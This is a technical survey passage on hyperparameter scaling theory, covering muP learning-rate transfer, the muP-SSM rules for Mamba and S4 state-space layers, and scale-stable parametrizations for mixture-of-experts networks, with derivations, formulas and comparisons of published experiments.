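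The μP table follows by substitution. The output weight matrix has $n$ inputs and one output, so its norm should be about $1/\sqrt n$, with entries of size $1/n$. Its gradient has norm about $\sqrt n$, so a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ gives an update with norm of order $1/\sqrt n$, as required.

This derivation is rigorous in its simplest setting, a deep linear network after one gradient step on one example, if the contributions to a feature's change do not cancel. Yang, Simon and Bernstein extend the argument to several steps, several inputs and nonlinear networks. The derivation gives orders of magnitude but does not predict a loss or a distribution of features. It is easy to apply to a new type of layer, and Chickering and colleagues applied it to grouped-query attention.

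The alignment may be weaker in real training than the argument assumes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* discusses a large empirical study from 2024 that questioned μP's alignment assumptions and found a different parametrization that performed at least as well.

### Widening a network in mid-training

*μpscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses μP to enlarge a partly trained model. A known method widens a network without changing its function by replacing each hidden neuron with $k$ copies and dividing the copies' outgoing weights by $k$. The paper proves that the original and wider networks keep computing the same function as each other throughout training if the wider network's learning rates are adjusted. For gradient descent, the learning rate for input weights is multiplied by $k$, the rate for hidden weights stays the same, and the rate for output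 weights is divided by $k$.

These are the μP ratios, derived without taking the infinite-width limit and valid for any number of steps. So for networks made of exact copies, the curve of loss against learning rate is identical at both widths. Ordinary wide networks start from fresh random weights, so learning-rate transfer between them still needs a separate explanation.

Exact copies receive identical updates, which leaves the extra width unused, so Ma and colleagues add a little random noise to the enlarged weights. The usual tensor-program theory assumes that the matrices start with independent entries, but the enlarged matrices contain repeated blocks of trained weights. Ma and colleagues extend the theory to this case and scale the noise with width so that, in the limit, it neither disappears nor overwhelms what the small model has learned. They also tune the procedure on small enlarged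 models and transfer the settings to bigger ones.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit itself rather than the learning rates it suggests. A metanetwork takes another network's weights and predicts a property of that network, such as its accuracy. Large trained networks are scarce and expensive, so it would help to train the metanetwork on small ones. Under μP, independently trained networks of different widths approach the same limit, and the metanetwork's predictions stayed accurate on networks up to 42 times wider than those it was trained on. Ma, Dayan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for fully connected networks, using the limit that Yang and Littwin derived. Under standard parametrization, the predictions carried over less well and the guarantee does not apply.

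## State-space models such as Mamba

Like recurrent networks, state-space models read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. The matrix that updates the state is usually diagonal, and its initial entries follow a fixed formula instead of being random. That formula conflicts with an assumption of the master theorem.

### From a differential equation to Mamba

S4, a state-space layer from 2021, starts from a linear differential equation for a state $x$ with $N_x$ coordinates, driven by an input $u$ with $N_u$ coordinates:

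$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Ax+Bu,\qquad y=Cx .$$

The diagonal entries of $A$ come from HiPPO, a theory of how a state of limited size can summarise a long history. A common choice is $-1,-2,\dots,-N_x$, which makes past inputs fade slowly from the first coordinates and quickly from the later ones.

Since words arrive in discrete steps, the layer needs a discretisation. The zero-order hold treats the input as constant for a time $\tau$ and solves the equation exactly over that interval:

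$$x_l=A'x_{l-1}+B'u_l,\qquad A'=e^{\tau A},\qquad B'=(A'-I)A^{-1}B .$$

Coordinate $m$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\tau m}$ of its old value and receives its new input multiplied by $\lambda_m=(1-e^{-\tau m})/m$. With $\tau=1$, this factor is 0.63 for the first coordinate, 0.10 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth. The simpler Euler rule, $B'=\tau B$, gives every coordinate the same factor.

S4 treats every item in the sequence alike. Mamba adds selection, which means that each item determines its own $\tau$, $B$ and $C$. The layer computes $B_l=W_Bu_l$ and $C_l=W_Cu_l$, each a list of $N_x$ numbers, and runs a separate recurrence for each of the $N_u$ channels:

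$$x_l^{(i)}=A_l'^{(i)}x_{l-1}^{(i)}+u_l^{(i)}B_l'^{(i)},\qquad y_l^{(i)}=C_l\cdot x_l^{(i)} .$$

Experiments in *Mamba* (2023) showed that letting $\tau$ depend on the input matters most, because $\tau$ works like a gate. A large $\tau$ erases the old state, and a small one preserves it.

### Two meanings of representable

In 2024, Vankadara, Xu and colleagues proved in *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* that S4 and Mamba cannot be represented in NE⊗OR⊤, Yang and Littwin's language for tensor programs. In 2023, Yang and Littwin had written that they "do not know of any neural network in the wild" that tensor programs cannot represent. They thought that even a smaller language than NE⊗OR⊤ would be enough, except for optimisers such as Adam.

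Their proof shows by induction that the coordinates of each vector in a program all have the same variance. The starting vectors have identically distributed coordinates. Multiplying by a random matrix preserves the equal variances, and so does applying a nonlinear function that treats all coordinates alike. A state-space layer does not preserve them. If every coordinate of $Bu$ has variance 1 and $\tau=1$, the first coordinate of the new state has variance 0.40, the tenth 0.01 and the hundredth 0.0001, so no single limit variable $Z$ can describe a typical coordinate.

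The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Yang and Littwin define a representable architecture by its list of steps alone, and they note that random sampling plays no role. S4 with $N_x=N_u$ meets this definition if we treat the diagonal entries as a vector of parameters, since the program can then apply exponentials and products coordinate by coordinate. S4 fails a separate condition of the master theorem, that the entries of each starting vector be independent and identically distributed. Vankadara and colleagues include that condition in their proof.

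Mamba with a growing state does not meet the symbolic definition either. Each channel trains its own diagonal entries, so the entries form an $N_u\times N_x$ matrix. The layer takes the exponential of each entry, but the language allows a parameter matrix only to multiply vectors.

The obstacle for S4 is therefore the initialisation, not the recurrence. If the diagonal entries were drawn independently from one distribution, the state's coordinates would also be identically distributed. This may be practical, since *Mamba* reports that random initialisations also work well.

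### Why the spectral condition fails

The spectral condition does not require a tensor program, so it might still have given the right scaling. It fixes the most that a matrix can stretch any vector, and it works when the matrix stretches a typical input by about that much. Let the entries of $B$ have standard deviation $\sigma_B$. Then

$$\lVert B'u\rVert^2\approx\sigma_B^2\,\lVert u\rVert^2\sum_{m}\lambda_m^2 .$$

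With $\tau=1$ the sum is about 0.97 for any large $N_x$, so $B'$ stretches a typical input by about $\sigma_B$. It stretches an input aligned with the first row by about $\sigma_B\sqrt{N_u}$, which is about 64 times as much for 4,096 channels. Because $\lambda_m$ decays, a few rows produce almost the whole state, and a random input is nearly perpendicular to all of them. A rule that sets the largest stretch correctly therefore makes the initial state too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{N_u}$.

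### The corrected sizes and learning rates

Vankadara and colleagues instead require the initial state to have length about $\sqrt{N_x}$ and each output to be of order 1. Take one Mamba channel with input 1, and let the other channels' inputs also be of order 1. Each coordinate of $W_Bu$ has variance of about $\sigma_B^2N_u$, so the squared length of the first state is a constant times $\sigma_B^2N_u$. Setting this to $N_x$ gives the first formula below. The output is $\sum_m C_m\lambda_mB_m$, with standard deviation proportional to $\sigma_B\sigma_CN_u$, and setting this to 1 gives the second:

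$$\sigma_B\sim\sqrt{\frac{N_x}{N_u}},\qquad \sigma_C\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_xN_u}} .$$

For $N_u=4{,}096$ and $N_x=256$, these are 0.25 and about 0.001, while the standard rule $1/\sqrt{N_u}$ gives 0.016 for both.

Vankadara and colleagues also state that the output becomes Gaussian, but the central limit theorem they cite requires every term's share of the variance to vanish. With $\tau=1$ the first coordinate accounts for about 41% of the variance however large $N_x$ is, so the output keeps heavier tails than a Gaussian. This does not affect the formulas for the initial sizes.

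The learning rates come from the first step of stochastic gradient descent. The gradients for $W_B$ and $W_C$ both contain the sum $\sum_i\bar y^{(i)}u^{(i)}$, where $\bar y^{(i)}$ is the gradient at the output of channel $i$ and has size about $1/N_u$. At initialisation the terms have random signs, so the sum is of order $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. For the updates to have an effect that neither vanishes nor blows up, the learning rates must scale as

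$$\eta_A\sim N_u,\qquad \eta_B\sim\frac{N_x}{\sqrt{N_u}},\qquad \eta_C\sim\frac{1}{N_x\sqrt{N_u}} .$$

Vankadara and colleagues call the full set of rules μP-SSM.

Rescaling $W_B$ and $W_C$ simplifies their rules. The output depends on these matrices only through products of one with the other, so it does not change if we divide $W_B$ by $\sqrt{N_x}$ and multiply $W_C$ by $\sqrt{N_x}$. To keep gradient descent the same, we also divide $\eta_B$ by $N_x$ and multiply $\eta_C$ by $N_x$. Both matrices then have the standard initial size $1/\sqrt{N_u}$ and a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, neither of which depends on the state size.

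These learning rates may not suit later steps. If training makes $\bar y^{(i)}$ and $u^{(i)}$ correlated, their sum can grow to order 1, which makes the updates about $\sqrt{N_u}$ times larger than intended. Attention scores divided by $\sqrt n$ have the same problem when queries and keys become correlated. Vankadara and colleagues extend their result to later steps by assuming that updates do not cancel the initial values, but that assumption does not rule out this growth.

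### Stability and transfer in the 2024 experiments

Vankadara and colleagues trained small Mamba language models with plain stochastic gradient descent. They made the state dimension eight times the number of channels, the reverse of the usual proportion, to bring out the effect of the decaying $\lambda_m$. Under μP-SSM, the coordinates of the states and outputs, and their first updates, stayed the same size as the model grew. Under ordinary μP with the zero-order hold, the states and their updates shrank. With the Euler rule, the states had the right size but the outputs blew up.

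They then tested learning-rate transfer with the more usual $N_u=16N_x$, training for 20,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Both μP-SSM and ordinary μP clearly beat standard parametrization, whose performance eventually fell as the models grew. μP-SSM was more stable at large learning rates. However, the best learning rate also appeared to transfer under ordinary μP, so the experiment does not show that transfer requires μP-SSM.

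### When the state size stays fixed

The derivation for Mamba takes $N_u$ to infinity before $N_x$ and assumes that the rest of the network is representable and follows μP. Vankadara and colleagues expect the same result when both sizes grow in proportion, but have not proved it.

In practice the state size often stays fixed. The standard Mamba implementation uses $N_x=16$ at every width, and Nemotron-H 8B, a production model that combines Mamba-2 and attention layers, uses 128. Growing the state in proportion to the width takes a lot of memory, because memory use grows with $N_uN_x$.

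With $N_x$ fixed, unequal variances no longer exclude Mamba, because its state is 16 vectors of length $N_u$, one for each position on the diagonal. These vectors may have different distributions, as long as the coordinates within each one are identically distributed. $\lambda_m$ also decays only slightly over 16 positions. Mamba draws its initial step sizes from the range 0.001 to 0.1, and at $\tau=0.01$ a single input gives the first coordinate only 16% more variance than the sixteenth.

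Selection is still an obstacle because $W_Bu$ and $W_Cu$, which now contain 16 numbers each, stay random in the limit when the weights have size $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, as attention scores divided by $\sqrt n$ do. The master theorem requires these numbers to converge to constants. For one layer at initialisation, it may be possible to treat them as given, as Sakai and colleagues did with attention scores.

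*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* tests the scaling rules at $N_x=16$, using AdamW on seven architectures, six of which contain Mamba layers:

| Rule | Best learning rate for pure Mamba at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 | Architectures in which the best rate moved |
|---|---|---|
| μP | 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 7 |
| μP-SSM | 3, 3, 1 | 6 of 7 |
| Standard | 0.010, 0.003, 0.003 | 7 of 7 |

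After 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 1, μP-SSM also had 5.6% to 7.7% higher loss than μP on three hybrid architectures. For one of these hybrids, the best learning rate under μP was still 1 at 1.24 billion parameters, for all three random seeds. The rates in the table are roughly a factor of three apart, so small shifts in the best rate would not be visible. A finer sweep of short runs on two hybrids found a best rate of about 1.5 at every width.

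This is good evidence for using plain μP with Adam at a fixed state size, but it does not refute the 2024 analysis by Vankadara and colleagues. They derived their learning rates for stochastic gradient descent, where the size of an update depends on the size of the gradient. Adam largely removes that dependence, so the extra factor of $N_u$ in $\eta_A$ mainly makes the updates too large. The standard Mamba code also uses $B'=\tau B$, for which Vankadara and colleagues give the slower growth $\eta_A\sim\sqrt{N_xN_u}$, but the hybrid experiments used their rule for the zero-order hold.

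A follow-up partly supports the 2024 results. It was closer to the original setting, with pure Mamba, stochastic gradient descent and $N_u=16N_x$. μP-SSM gave lower loss than μP at every width for learning rates from 0.3 to 30, and μP caught up only at a learning rate of 100.

Measurements on hybrids trained with stochastic gradient descent also suggest that the rule does not hold beyond the first step. Under μP-SSM, the first update to $B$ was almost independent of width, scaling as $N_u^{0.006}$, but updates between steps 100 and 199 scaled as $N_u^{1.35}$. This growth with width is consistent with the concern about correlated gradients, though the fixed state size and different discretisation could also contribute.

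Activations in the hybrids varied with width under every rule tested, including the one whose learning rate transferred. So the 2024 finding that μP gives the wrong activation sizes is compatible with learning rate transfer.

### Extending the theory

Vankadara and colleagues suggest extending tensor programs by replacing the assumption of identical distributions with weaker conditions, such as those under which the law of large numbers or the central limit theorem holds for terms with different distributions. They leave this to future work. The HiPPO matrix would still be difficult, because with a fixed $\tau$ the first few coordinates keep a large share of the variance no matter how many others there are. Ma and colleagues, writing on metanetworks in October 2026, still described the existing framework as covering the training of "all standard architectures".

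Developers have scaled these models in several ways. *FM4NPP* (2025) adopts μP-SSM for a Mamba-based model of nuclear and particle physics. Falcon-H1, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, uses 35 separately tuned multipliers. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) uses this tuning as a baseline for multipliers learned during training. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) combines μP with Depth-μP and removes weight decay from some parameters.

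Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, avoids the infinite-width limit and calculates exactly how a linear recurrence behaves at width $n$. The recurrence repeatedly applies one dense matrix of complex Gaussian weights with variance $1/n$. Seleznova counts the ways of pairing the weights, much as Muça Cirone and colleagues did for networks with separate matrices. If the initial state has mean square 1, then after $k$ steps without further input the expected mean square is

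$$\frac{n\,(P_+-P_-)}{(k+1)(k+2)},\qquad\text{where}\quad P_\pm=\Big(1\pm\frac1n\Big)\Big(1\pm\frac2n\Big)\cdots\Big(1\pm\frac{k+1}n\Big).$$

The infinite-width limit is 1 for any fixed $k$. At width 10,000, the formula gives 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200 and 9.9 after 300. It makes the known $\sqrt n$ threshold for linear recurrences precise and also applies to the gradients. These numbers do not apply to S4 or Mamba, whose diagonal matrices shrink every coordinate of the old state at each step.

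## Mixture-of-experts networks

In Mamba, the right scaling depended on whether the state grew with the width. A mixture-of-experts network has more sizes that can either grow with the width or stay fixed. It replaces the fully connected layer in a transformer block with $M$ small networks, called experts, and uses only $K$ of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Developers can then add parameters without adding much computation per token. The language model Mixtral 8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256.

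### Four sizes that can grow

Let $h$ be the vector of $N$ activations that enters the layer. The router, a matrix $Q$ with one row per expert, gives expert $i$ the score $(Qh)_i$, and a sigmoid turns the score into a gate $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The layer runs the $K$ experts with the highest scores and outputs

$$\frac1K\sum_{i\ \text{active}}s_i\,V_i\,\varphi(U_ih),$$

which a skip connection normally adds to $h$. Each expert has $N_e$ hidden neurons, so $U_i$ is an $N_e\times N$ matrix and $V_i$ is $N\times N_e$.

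"Infinite width" is ambiguous here because $N$, $N_e$, $M$ and $K$ can all grow. If the number of experts is fixed and each gets wider, each expert averages over more of its own neurons and becomes predictable. If the number of experts grows while each keeps 64 neurons, individual experts stay random and only averages over experts converge. If both the number and width of experts grow, the limit can depend on how fast one grows relative to the other.

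Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, derive a DMFT limit for three cases:

- Wider experts: $N$ and $N_e$ grow in proportion, with $M$ and $K$ fixed. Neurons become independent draws from common distributions, one for the main network and one for each expert. The equations still track the $M$ experts one by one.
- More experts: $N$, $M$ and $K$ grow in proportion, with $N_e$ fixed. Each expert, together with its router score, becomes a random draw from a distribution that changes during training, like an attention head in the many-head limit.
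- Joint growth: all four sizes grow in proportion. Under μP the limit has three levels, with neurons of the main network, experts, and neurons inside each expert.

The μP learning rates for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) differ between these cases, while those for Adam do not:

| Weights | Adam, all cases | SGD, wider experts | SGD, more experts | SGD, joint growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router $Q$ | $1/N$ | $1/N$ | $M/N$ | Constant |
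| Expert input $U_i$ | $1/N$ | Constant | $M/N$ | $M$ |
| Expert output $V_i$ | $1/N_e$ | Constant | $MN$ | $M$ |

The gradient for $V_i$ contains a factor of $1/M$ from the average over experts and a factor of $1/N$ from the network's output weights. Since $V_i$ has $N_e$ inputs, the entries of its update should be about $1/N_e$. The SGD learning rate must therefore be proportional to $MN/N_e$, which gives all three entries in the last row.

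The initial variances are $1/N$ for $U_i$ and $1/N_e$ for $V_i$. The router has variance $1/N^2$, like any output layer, when the number of experts is fixed, and $1/N$ when that number grows.

In *$\mu$-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025) had already found the Adam rules for wider experts by treating expert matrices as hidden weights and the router as output weights. In their experiments, the best learning rate carried over between widths even when they left the router unscaled, so the experiments do not show that the router rule matters. Transfer failed when they split the experts into more, smaller ones, a case their theory does not cover.

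### A term that vanishes in the average

Vankadara and colleagues found that μP worked much as it does in ordinary networks when the experts grew wider. In the other two cases, it met its formal criteria but did not reliably improve results with scale or keep the best learning rate fixed. They trained networks with one expert layer for 1,000 steps on TinyImageNet. Larger networks often did worse, and with SGD the best learning rate often rose with size until it reached the largest stable value. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation because they tuned six multipliers jointly at width 128, using at least 15,625 runs for each combination of parametrization and growth case.

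Before training, each expert's output has coordinates of order 1, but the experts have independent weights, so their outputs point in unrelated directions. Averaging $M$ of them gives a vector with coordinates of about $1/\sqrt M$. If all experts are active and have equal gates, the averaged output is 35% as large as a single expert's with 8 experts, and 6% as large with 256.

A gradient step on $V_i$, by contrast, changes the expert's output on the same input by a negative multiple of the gradient at the layer's output. That gradient is the same for every expert, so the changes all point in the same direction and do not cancel when averaged.

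After some training, the averaged output therefore contains terms of different sizes:

| Part of the averaged output | More experts | Joint growth |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights acting on the initial input | $1/\sqrt M$ | $1/\sqrt M$ |
| Initial weights acting on changes in the input | $1/\sqrt M$ | $1/\sqrt M$ |
| Updates to $U_i$, passed on by the initial $V_i$ | $1/\sqrt M$ | 1 |
| Updates to $V_i$ | 1 | 1 |

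The third row differs because an expert with few neurons has an output that can span only a few of the $N$ directions. Each such expert maps the shared gradient mostly to a direction specific to that expert, and these directions largely cancel across experts. When $N_e$ grows with $N$, each expert preserves a substantial part of the shared direction.

The μP criteria apply to each weight matrix separately and do not constrain the average over experts, so a network can meet them despite this imbalance. They also require updates to have full effect at some step, but not necessarily the first. When a network grows by adding experts of fixed width, the first SGD step on $U_i$ changes the expert's hidden neurons by only about $1/\sqrt N$. Full-size changes begin after $V_i$ has moved, so larger networks start learning later. After 1,000 steps in the SGD experiments, the changes that reached the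 average through the initial weights were still smaller in larger networks.

μP has a well-defined DMFT limit in all three cases. The existence of a limit therefore does not guarantee that finite networks improve steadily as they approach it.

### The Maximally Scale-Stable Parameterization

Vankadara and colleagues replace the μP criteria with a stricter one. They split every weight into its initial value and its update, multiply out the network, and require each resulting term to have an effect of order 1 in both the forward and the backward pass. This criterion gives μP again for ordinary fully connected networks and transformers, but for expert layers it gives the Maximally Scale-Stable Parameterization (MSSP), which makes a different correction in each case.

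When the number of experts $M$ grows and their width stays fixed, MSSP raises the initial variance of $V_i$ from $1/N_e$ to $M/N_e$. With 256 experts, each expert's output has coordinates of size about 16, and the average of the outputs has coordinates of size about 1. The large intermediate values could cause numerical precision problems when $M$ is very large, though software can compute the average without storing them.

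One can also derive this correction from ordinary μP by placing all the experts' hidden neurons side by side. They form one layer of $MN_e$ neurons, and the matrix leading out of it consists of the blocks $V_i/K$. Ordinary μP gives the entries of this matrix a variance proportional to $1/(MN_e)$. Since $K$ is proportional to $M$, the entries of $V_i$ must have variance proportional to $M/N_e$. The learning rates in the table also match those for a single wide layer. The uncorrected rule sets the initial size of each expert as if it were a layer by itself.

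With joint growth, the same change would make gradients at the experts' hidden neurons too large by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. MSSP instead gives all experts the same initial $U$ and $V$. Their outputs then differ only in the gates, so they do not cancel in the average. The router sends different tokens to different experts, and the experts diverge during training. The shared initial weights add a fourth level to the DMFT description. Sharing would not be enough for experts of fixed width, because it would leave several imbalances in the gradients.

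With wider experts, MSSP only sets the initial router weights to zero, which made little difference in practice. With these weights at zero, the network needs another source of randomness to separate the experts. If every expert contributes and nothing breaks the symmetry, then in the limit the router stays uniform and the experts remain identical throughout training.

Vankadara and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of normalising the averaged output, but it did not work. Normalisation multiplies all the terms by the same factor, so their proportions still change with network size. It also enlarges backpropagated gradients by a factor of about $\sqrt N$ at initialisation when experts have fixed width.

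With MSSP, the TinyImageNet networks improved steadily with size, and the best learning rate stayed about the same. The larger tests trained transformers of up to 2.5 billion parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of text. The best learning rate again transferred, and larger models did better, both with more experts and with joint growth.

These transformers used AdamW, but the DMFT derivation covers only SGD. Vankadara and colleagues derived the Adam rules heuristically, so their largest experiments support those rules more directly than the DMFT theory. The runs were also short, at about one token per parameter for the largest model. Under μP the imbalance partly corrects itself during training, so longer runs might narrow the gap between the two parametrizations.

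### A concurrent derivation

Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, independently derived a DMFT limit for joint growth and drew a more favourable conclusion about μP-type rules. They keep the active fraction $K/M$ fixed. In the limit, choosing the top $K$ experts then becomes a threshold rule, under which an expert is active if its score plus a trainable bias lies in the top $K/M$ of the distribution.

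They also let the depth $L$ grow, and find that the limit depends on the ratio

$$\alpha_\star=\frac{N}{N_e\,M\,L}.$$

If this ratio tends to zero, the activations follow a differential equation from layer to layer, and the same equation holds for many combinations of sizes. If it tends to a positive number, random noise enters at every layer. For a network with $N=1{,}024$, 64 experts of 256 neurons and 24 layers, the ratio is about 0.003, so in practice the noise is probably small.

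Their experiments started from a model with width 512, 8 layers and 4 experts, one of them active. They mostly changed one size at a time, and the best learning rate and initial weight scale carried over to models of about 2 billion parameters. Transfer also held in a few runs that changed several sizes together, up to 2.54 billion parameters. They first had to tune constant multipliers on the small model, because otherwise training could become unstable and the router overloaded some experts.

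For joint growth with Adam, the rules of Jiang and colleagues are nearly the same as the μP rules that Vankadara and colleagues found unreliable. In both theories, the contribution of the initial expert weights vanishes. Jiang and colleagues find that its variance is proportional to $N/(N_eM)$, which is of order $1/M$ when $N_e$ grows with $N$. Vankadara and colleagues regard this disappearance as a defect, but for Jiang and colleagues it helps explain why networks of different shapes approach the same limit.

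Skip connections may explain part of the disagreement. The TinyImageNet networks had none, so everything the output layer received had to pass through the average over experts. Transformers have them, so a weak average does less harm. But Vankadara and colleagues also report that μP was unreliable in transformers, so skip connections cannot be the whole explanation.

When experts have fixed width, the two theories agree more closely than the comparisons in their papers suggest. Jiang and colleagues give $V_i$ an initial standard deviation of $\sqrt N/N_e$, a rule they state for experts whose width grows at least in proportion to $N$. If $N_e$ is fixed and $M$ is proportional to $N$, this standard deviation grows like $\sqrt M$, exactly as in MSSP. Their theory allows a fixed $N_e$, but they did not test that case. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) proposes a similar limit,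 with an average over neurons inside an average over experts, but states it only informally and requires the experts to become wide.

### More experts with the same number active

None of the three cases covers the common practice of adding experts while keeping the number active per token fixed. The active fraction $K/M$ then tends to zero, and each expert receives a shrinking share of the training tokens. When Jiang and colleagues kept one expert active and raised the total, the best learning rate changed. Małaśnicki and colleagues saw only a slight shift in a similar test and could not tell whether it was real.

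In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), doubling both the active and the total number of experts barely changed the best settings, which supports holding the fraction of active experts fixed. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) considers it unclear whether rules derived for width extend to changes in this fraction, and handles the two in separate steps. *Complete-muE* (2026) also uses two steps, combining a width rule for a network with every expert active and a correction for switching most of them off. It predicts that the best settings drift mildly as experts are added, and its experiments show this drift.

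### Which cases fit a tensor program

A tensor program has a fixed number of lines and matrices, but it can handle wider experts by listing all $M$ of them separately. Selecting the top $K$ is harder. Under μP the initial router scores all tend to zero, and ranking is discontinuous where scores are equal, so the master theorem for programs with averages does not apply. Which experts are selected depends on score differences of about $1/\sqrt N$ and stays random at any width. One could hold the selection fixed and average over it afterwards, as Sakai and colleagues did with attention scores, or use random biases to separate the experts' scores.

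When the number of experts $M$ grows and their width $N_e$ stays fixed, a program cannot give each expert its own lines, but it can group neurons across experts. It collects the first hidden neuron of every expert into one vector of length $M$, the second into another, and so on, for $N_e$ vectors in total. The router scores form one more vector of length $M$, and multiplying by the gates is a coordinatewise function. The layer then needs only a fixed number of matrices, whose dimensions grow in proportion. The top-$K$ threshold would require a small extension of the language, because the threshold is a quantile and the language provides only averages. Under the uncorrected μP rule, such a program would give zero for the layer's output at initialization.

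A tensor program cannot express joint growth of the widths and the number of experts $M$, because the number of large matrices then grows with the width. Placing these matrices side by side does not solve the problem, since the result has about $N^2$ columns and only $N$ rows. If the experts share initial weights, the first forward pass needs only one pair of matrices, which a program can express, but after the first updates each expert needs its own lines in the program. One could instead take the widths to infinity with $M$ fixed and then increase $M$, much as *Tensor Programs VI* did with depth, but this would require a proof that the order of the limits does not matter. The DMFT derivation lets all the sizes grow together, but Vankadara and colleagues describe it as rigorous by a physicist's standard and leave a full proof open.
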